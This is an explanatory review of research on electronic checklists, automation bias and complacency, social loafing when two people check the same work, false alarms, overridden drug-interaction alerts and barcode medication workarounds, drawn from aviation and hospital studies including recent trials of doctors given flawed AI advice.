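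### How much to leave to the pilot

The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommended a mixture of sensed and unsensed items, partly because a computer cannot verify a briefing. It was also concerned that pilots who know the computer senses everything may stop scanning the controls and lose the awareness of the aircraft that scanning gives them. It accepted that a designer might deliberately leave an item to the pilot even where a sensor was available.

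A sensed checklist can catch more mistakes than a paper one and still not improve safety if pilots come to rely on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew forgets to set an item on one flight in 100, and that reading a paper checklist catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. The item is then wrong on one flight in 1,000. A sensed checklist that catches 99 out of 100 cuts this to one in 10,000. But if the pilots rely on the screen and start forgetting the item on one flight in ten, the rate goes back up to one in 1,000. General experiments on automation bias are meant to measure how much people relax in this way.

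Pilots sometimes have a good reason to skip a checklist item, so they need an override. The authority recommends recording a skipped item as "not needed" or "not applicable", never as "completed", so that anyone who reviews the list can tell it was skipped. It also suggests distinguishing items that a pilot has marked from items that the aircraft has confirmed, although each extra symbol or colour makes the screen harder to read.

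Most checklists should reset at the end of a flight, but a computer may have difficulty telling when one flight has ended and the next has begun. If it resets the list too late, a crew could find ticks left over from the previous flight. Sensed items would correct themselves, but a briefing marked by hand on the earlier flight would still appear to be done.

The 777 leaves completed lines on the screen in green, while the Airbus A320 clears them. Clearing a line reduces clutter and shows the crew only the remaining work, but they can no longer see at a glance what they have done. The UK Civil Aviation Authority favoured leaving a completed line in view long enough for the crew to review it and reverse a mistake.

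Much of this advice rests on expert judgment. Nicholls and Leathley (2000), who produced it for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describe their method in *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*. They held a workshop with pilots and other specialists, watched crews in simulators and on commercial flights, and collected more than 140 possible benefits and hazards. Published research supported many of their recommendations on matters such as lettering and colour. They considered experiments on how pilots and the checklist work together generally impractical, and relied largely on subjective judgment for that part of the guidance. The authority withdrew the guidance in November 2026, having already warned that European rules had made parts of it out of date.

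### Checklists that choose the procedure or carry it out

The 777's electronic checklist also selects a procedure when it receives a fault message, which saves a busy crew from searching through a handbook. But if the aircraft fails to recognise the fault, the crew may get no help or the wrong help. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warned that pilots might accept the offered checklist too easily.

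*Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes a simulator session in which researchers blocked three pitot tubes one after another on two recently certified types of aircraft. Pitot tubes are small forward-facing probes used to measure airspeed, and ice or volcanic ash can block them. On one type, after the third blockage, the computer displayed a message that the standby airspeed display had failed, when it was the only one still correct. A checklist chosen from that message would have led the crew to distrust the correct display. Meanwhile, the automation stayed engaged and followed the false readings, and in a descent it would have added power until the aircraft exceeded its design limits.

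The main experiment tested a way to help crews understand a fault for themselves. Twelve US airline crews dealt with a hydraulic leak and a blocked pitot tube in a Boeing 737 simulator. They used an ordinary interactive checklist for one fault and, for the other, a shorter checklist with a diagram showing what had failed in the affected system and what still worked. The pilots responded significantly better with the shorter checklist and diagram.

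The size of that improvement is uncertain because of the order of the flights. Every crew first flew a routine trip with the new displays, then handled one fault with the old displays, and finally handled the other fault with the new ones. By then the pilots had practised with the new displays and had just dealt with an emergency, which could explain some of the improvement. A difference in difficulty between the faults does not explain it, because the researchers swapped the faults between crews. The experiment also tested the diagrams and the shorter checklists together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

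In these systems the pilot still carries out the procedure. Engineers have also been working on checklists that operate the controls themselves, which could free the crew to fly the aircraft and plan the landing during a complicated failure. Sensing a switch's position is less useful in such a checklist, because the computer would be checking its own command rather than a pilot's action. It would have to measure the result instead, such as the pump's pressure.

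The computer could still choose the wrong procedure. If it relied on the same faulty sensor to select a checklist, carry out the steps and confirm the result, every line could turn green while the aircraft's condition got worse. Asking the pilot to confirm a step such as shutting down an engine would help only if the pilot checked other instruments before agreeing. To test such a checklist properly, researchers would have to include some cases where it selects the wrong procedure and count how often the crew stops it. A trial in which it always chose correctly could show lower workload and satisfied pilots without revealing whether anyone was still checking its choices.

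## How people behave when a check is usually right

In the NASA checklist experiment, crews with electronic lists may have looked less carefully at their engines, but 12 crews were too few to tell. Larger experiments have tested for automation bias, the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search for information, by building mistakes into an automated aid and counting how many of them people catch. Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong automated message despite contrary evidence.

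Complacency, a related idea, means checking automation less often than its known reliability warrants. Whether a person is complacent depends on how often they check, not on whether anything goes wrong.

### An aid that was right 94% of the time

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates "flew" a simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 waypoint and gauge events.

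Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do, while the others had only the map and the gauges. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed the wrong instruction on 3.92 of six occasions. Only one of them resisted every wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group still responded correctly to more events overall. Subtracting their errors from the totals shows where the difference came from:

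| | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the total score, because it added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 events where it failed. Whether to use such an aid depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving the total once it failed on about one event in five. At the failure rate Skitka used, it would have done more harm than good if each event on which it failed mattered more than 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one. In an aircraft or a hospital, one missed emergency can outweigh many routine successes.

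The unaided students look surprisingly good in the middle rows, noticing 97% of the six unannounced events although they handled only 82% of the ordinary ones correctly. This may be partly because any response to the six events, even a wrong one, counted as noticing them. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between the groups.

The aided students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. They followed the moving target no better than the unaided students and found the work just as hard, so the aid did not noticeably free their attention. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. That feeling might have led them to stop looking, or they might have reported it because they had already been relying on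 the aid.

### Pilots and a false fire message

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits instead of students earning course credit, who have little at stake. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the engine display.

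During the flight, the display showed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Responding quickly to a fire message can be sensible, because waiting is dangerous if the fire is real. The experiment had no group of pilots who learned of the fire another way, so it cannot show that pilots would have been more careful with a human colleague's report. But by the pilots' own standard, they should have looked for a second sign before acting.

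Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing signs they would have expected but that were not there. A pilot who reports confirming the fire may therefore be sincere but wrong. This makes it hard to tell from interviews whether pilots skipped the other instruments or looked at them and discounted what they saw. Accident investigators face the same difficulty when they ask a surviving crew what it checked.

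Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable causes careful checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

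### Does it help to tell people to verify?

Skitka tested the effect of instructions on another 144 students, using a shorter version of the same task. She told one group that they could check the aid against the map and gauges, and a second group that they must. A third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

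| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told they must verify, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the teaching about errors made a significant difference. With it, people followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than four in ten. The word "Verify" had no measurable effect.

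No version of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The on-screen reminder did not help because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. To catch an unannounced event, the students had to keep scanning the gauges without a prompt. The third group had learned to do this, but they still missed as many events as the others.

### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. An operator with several jobs cannot watch everything. The manual jobs visibly go wrong if nobody does them, while the automated job usually goes well unwatched, so the operator gives more time to the manual jobs. Each time the automation works unwatched, the operator learns that watching it was unnecessary.

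Cymek, Jahn and Manzey call this process learned carelessness in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). People can become careless in this way without deciding to trust the machine or overestimating its reliability, which fits Skitka's finding that students relied on an aid they underrated.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh shows how workload affects people's ability to catch automation failures. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and the participants had to notice and step in. They caught few of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and many more when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures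 whether or not the reliability varied.

In this account, visible changes in a system's performance give the operator a reason to look again, and a system with constant reliability shows none. Nobody would make a safety check erratic on purpose, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. By their account, practice with a system that nearly always works gives people more of the experience that taught them not to look. Researchers have tested a different kind of practice, in which the system fails, as a remedy.

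Recent studies of AI advice also suggest that workload and effort matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical professionals analysing tissue images shifted their judgments further towards an AI's suggestions when under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

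Attention can also fail after a person has looked. Someone can open the right display, look at a reading that contradicts the automation and not take it in. A count of glances or mouse clicks will record this as a check.

### When checking less is the right choice

A person who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their time well. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 times, a check takes 5 seconds and always catches the error, and an uncaught error takes ten minutes to put right. Each check then saves an average of only 0.6 seconds, so checking every time would waste time. If an uncaught error did harm equivalent to ten hours of lost time, each check would save an average of 36 seconds and be worth making every time.

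Skitka's experiment is open to the objection that obeying the aid was a reasonable strategy for anyone who cared mainly about the total score and wanted to save effort. A student who obeyed it blindly could have scored 88 out of 100. The aided students averaged 88.67, and the unaided students, who had to watch the gauges, scored below 88. A better strategy was to glance at the gauges as well, because they were always right and would have exposed every wrong instruction.

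In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki took the objection further, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because a person who checks an instrument as often as they should will still miss some failures. If an instrument should be checked once a minute and a fault shows on it for ten seconds, an ideal operator will miss that fault five times out of six. To show complacency, researchers have to measure how often people look and compare that with how often they should.

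Researchers have tried to do so in two ways. One is to calculate the best pattern of looking from the costs of each task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a simulated flight with one automated task and found that the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. It also applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. This supports the idea of complacency, but the conclusion depends on whether the costs built into the model are right.

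The other method is to specify the required checks and record whether people carry them out. In the simulated chemical plant that Cymek and colleagues used, an automated controller diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. Participants could see the raw data only by clicking on them, and they needed two specific readings to verify each diagnosis. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers could count incomplete checks even though the controller never made a mistake during the experiment. This method avoids mistaking bad luck for complacency, but it doesn't show whether the required checks were worth the effort.

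A check may also be worthwhile for others but not for the operator, because each check takes the operator time and effort, while most of the harm from a missed failure may fall on passengers or patients. Occasional checks also have some value simply because anyone who stops checking a system that has been reliable will not find out if it becomes less so.

### Two people checking the same thing

Employers often respond to these problems by adding a second person. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but one also steered and the other also solved multiplication problems. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the people working alone.

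One likely reason is social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard at a task they share. Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so her results cannot confirm this. Cymek and colleagues measured checking after telling half of their 36 participants that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same controller. These participants fully verified an average of 84.56 of 144 diagnoses, compared with 112.28 for those who believed they were solely responsible. The gap grew during the 48-minute session.

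The researchers then counted the diagnoses that at least one of the two partners had verified, which averaged 125.00. If each partner had worked as hard as the people on their own, and if their lapses had been independent, the pair would have covered about 137. The shortfall was about half of the benefit expected from adding a second person.

Pairs verified 11% more diagnoses than people working alone (125 against 112), but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion, and a larger one might have confirmed the improvement. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) provides stronger evidence from two further experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working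 alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, the loafing disappeared and pairs had an advantage. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment by the same group, also found that expected feedback reduced loafing.

People can also loaf when they check one after the other. In an experiment Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, two people inspected the quality of chemical products in turn. Second inspectors who found that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less over time, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

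*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), from the same university, replaced the first inspector with a robot. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them got boards where the robot had already marked the defects. The robot was right for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

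Both groups felt they had tried hard and searched nearly the whole surface of each board, so a supervisor watching them work would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers suspected that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. The robot's marks might also have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

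### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), by the British consultancy Human Reliability, distinguishes independent double checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer and asks the second to confirm it. If the first nurse has misread 1.5 milligrams as 15, a colleague who hears "15" before looking at the prescription is more likely to misread it too.

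*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent double-checking or examine whether nurses carried it out. Many of the nurses may never have checked independently, so the review does not show that independent checks fail.

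Ordinary hospital records could also make double-checking look less useful than it is, because hospitals tend to require it for the most dangerous and complicated medicines, which probably produce more errors to begin with. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar doses to one check or two and observe how nurses carry out the checks. A second check needs to prevent enough errors to justify taking a nurse away from other patients.

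The order of events seems to matter with AI too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first is in much the same position as the nurse who has already heard "15".

### Doctors given wrong advice by AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

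| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap between those scores and the ones for wrong suggestions overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have with no suggestions.

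A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

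*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered ChatGPT recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning across all six, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those assigned to wrong advice may never have read it.

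The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. The doctors missed some of the errors despite having taken a 20-hour course, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of 72 physicians, again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

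*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study that did include a baseline. In a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made them much more likely to be right, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what they achieved without any. As in Skitka's experiment, the net effect depends on how often the aid is right.

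Explanations of an AI's predictions give doctors something to check, but they produced no statistically significant improvement in accuracy in a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who saw systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% of the time with them.

In all these trials, the planted errors were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Doctors who saw three wrong recommendations in six cases may well have become suspicious. If the attention account is right, they would check less when using a system that erred once in several hundred cases, so a larger share of its errors might get through, even though there would be fewer of them. Testing this would take thousands of cases.

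### How general is the effect?

The size of the effect depends a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers, who earn more by working fast and were judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs showed a much weaker effect or none. The mammogram study, however, found a large effect in radiologists doing familiar work.

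People may also be responding to advice in general rather than to automation in particular. In an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. If people respond this way to any advice, replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's would not remove the problem. This explanation applies less to omission errors, where the person goes wrong because no advice arrives.

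Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These percentages are not directly comparable to the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the 9.0% is 143 cases out of the whole public sample.

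Rejecting correct advice also limits what a human checker can add to a very accurate system. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to double-check its work made the results significantly worse. Overruling the system improves results only if the checker is right more often than the system when they disagree. The students could do this by looking at a gauge that was always correct, but a doctor reading the same scan as the AI has no such gauge, and more suspicion will make the doctor reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

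## False alarms and the bypassing of checks

People rely too heavily on a check that is usually right, but they may ignore or bypass one that keeps interrupting them for no good reason. This can happen even with a very accurate warning, because most of its alarms will be false if the danger is rare enough.

### Why an accurate warning is often wrong

Suppose crews leave the flaps or another control in the wrong position on one takeoff in 10,000. A warning sounds on 99% of those takeoffs and on 0.1% of the rest. In a million takeoffs, it would sound on 99 of the 100 misconfigured ones and on about 1,000 of the others, so only about 9% of the warnings would be true.

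A pilot who made 500 takeoffs a year would hear a false warning about once every two years and a true one about once every 20.

The share of warnings that are true depends on both the device and how common the danger is. If crews misconfigured the aircraft on one takeoff in 100, 91% of the same device's warnings would be true. If better training cut their mistakes to one in 100,000, only 1% of the warnings would be true, and the device would seem less reliable even though it hadn't changed.

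Many warnings sound when a measurement crosses a threshold, which the designer can move. The table shows the effect of moving it, assuming the measurement follows one bell curve on safe takeoffs and another of the same width on misconfigured ones. The second row is the warning described above.

| False-alarm rate | Misses per million takeoffs | False warnings per million takeoffs | Share of warnings that are true |
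|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 12.5 | about 10 | 90% |

Going from the second row to the third removes 900 false warnings and adds 3.5 misses, or one extra miss for about every 260 false warnings avoided. A designer who thinks a miss is more than 260 times as bad as a false warning should stay with the second row. Only a better sensor, which would move the two curves further apart, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

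That reasoning assumes that crews act on every warning. If they always acted on warnings from the less sensitive setting, they would have to act on more than 96% of the true warnings from the more sensitive one to be equally well protected. A small loss of trust could therefore cancel the benefit of the more sensitive setting. A crew that silences the warning at the circuit breaker, as the FAA feared MD-80 crews were doing, gets no benefit at either setting.

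### Do people stop responding?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less often or more slowly to true alarms after hearing many false ones. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance.

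Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested both ideas on student pilots. The students used a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert warned them of these aircraft, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time. For 12 students, a typical run of 80 aircraft included ten misses and ten false alarms. Another 12 had an alert with a lower threshold, which produced four misses and 16 false alarms.

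The students whose alert gave more false alarms were not significantly slower to respond overall, though they took about a second longer in some conditions, such as when the steering was easy. They were much better at telling which aircraft were a threat, and their steering errors were about 11% smaller. The steering result fits Meyer's distinction, because people whose alert rarely misses anything can spend less time watching the traffic. The researchers could not fully explain the gain in accuracy.

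This was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because the share of true alerts fell only from 78% to 72%. Students in both groups had good reason to act on the alerts. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending the result to rare dangers, where most alerts may be false. They also cited earlier laboratory work, including a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues, in which people complied less as false alarms became more common.

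They also tried an alert with a middle "maybe" level, which in principle lets people give doubtful warnings less attention. It brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment it made the steering worse.

A study of real air traffic control gave a different result from the earlier laboratory work. Controllers who handle aircraft between airports have a conflict alert, which warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, which is correct when an alert is false, and the researchers found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were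 true or that responses were slower. A conference paper on the same work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals, with 47% of 497 alerts false at five centres, and reaches the same conclusion.

The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. That may be why false alerts did so little harm, and the finding may apply less to people who cannot quickly verify an alarm. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, compared with 9% in the takeoff example. The study compared only five centres, so it could have missed a small effect.

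Other counts of controllers' alerts are worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts, which included correct alerts that were no use to the controller. The estimate was based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it might have counted a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance. It therefore could not reveal a cry-wolf effect.

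*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes an extreme case in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. A cry-wolf effect seems most likely where almost every alert is false, but two true alerts are too few to measure one.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have much more data on people dismissing warnings. When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a harmful interaction with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

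*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated the rate at 90% from 16 studies. Results varied widely between studies in both reviews, so neither average is a good guide to a particular hospital.

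The number of alerts alone can make careful reading impractical. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where software produced 4.4 million alerts and staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines. At that rate, a doctor who ordered 60 medicines and spent ten seconds on each alert would need more than half an hour to read them.

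Many overrides are justified. A doctor may already know about a drug interaction and plan to watch for it, or the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened their alerts to limit unimportant ones. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

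If that share applied to every override in the study, doctors and other providers would have accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overridden 41 and wrongly overridden 19. This estimate is rough because the sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. But it shows why a 60% override rate does not mean that 60% of alerts led to a mistake.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Wong and colleagues counted drug events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. They found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference suggests that the people judging the overrides were identifying real risk, but it does not prove that obeying the alerts would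 have prevented the events, since the patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

One hospital made it much harder to override drug interaction alerts carelessly by requiring doctors to contact a pharmacist, hear why the combination was dangerous and get a password that changed every day. According to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These doctors had heard about the risk rather than simply clicking a button without reading, but knowing about a risk does not guarantee a good decision.

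Whether a patient has taken a drug before also affects how often clinicians override alerts about it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, based on the paper's published counts, about 4% for those who had not. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, or they may have been renewing an old prescription out of habit, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

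Ranking alerts by importance changes how people respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped just under 1%. Yet reminders far outnumbered mandatory alerts, by more than 52,000 to 3,427. These rates do not show that people judge mandatory alerts more carefully, because such alerts also put more pressure on them to comply.

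Some alerts appear in the wrong situations because of how they were designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. That clinician had no reason to act on it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts too.

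Researchers often call this alert fatigue, but high override rates alone do not establish it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in a review of earlier reviews, found that the criteria for alert fatigue were poorly defined. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts may be tired of them, or may have correctly judged that those alerts do not apply. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that the computer also records an override when a doctor overrides an alert but then responds to the warning by ordering a heart test or stopping one of the drugs.

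It is also uncertain how much patients benefit when doctors follow the alerts. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven. A hospital that aimed only to lower its override rate could do so by pressing doctors to accept alerts they had good reason to reject.

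### Workarounds for barcode checks

With drug-order alerts, the doctor usually sees the warning and overrides it. Staff can also use a workaround, a way of getting the job done that avoids a required check before it produces a warning. Some of the best evidence on why people use workarounds comes from hospital barcode systems.

Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and on the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the patient's orders and warns of a mismatch. The system is meant to confirm that the right patient is getting the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time.

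For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and hospital leaders, and attended meetings about the system. At one hospital, they took part in an exercise that mapped how each step of giving a medicine could fail. They also analysed one month of computer logs from the other four, covering more than 300,000 doses. No single method would have been enough, because a log records the reason a nurse enters but not what the nurse did, and an observer may see a shortcut without learning the reason for it.

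The study identified 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's barcode or reading the medicine's label. In another, they recorded a dose as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added an unauthorised one, such as preparing several patients' medicines at once or scanning a copy of a patient's barcode that was not attached to the patient.

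That last workaround is especially misleading. The computer records a match after comparing the order with a piece of paper, and the log would look the same as if the nurse had scanned the wristband. A manager looking for workarounds in the override figures would miss it.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. These overrides include cases where the barcode would not scan, as well as those where the computer warned of a mismatch. The reasons staff entered point mostly to the equipment:

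| Reason entered in the log | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, cause not specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode or wristband missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery, or broken or unavailable equipment | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| No need to scan | 3 | 1 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

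The first three rows account for about nine in ten overrides. They may overstate the equipment's share, because a nurse who never tried to scan could easily enter "would not scan" as the reason. But the researchers saw many of the faults themselves. They identified 31 causes of workarounds, 12 of which came from how the hospital organised the work.
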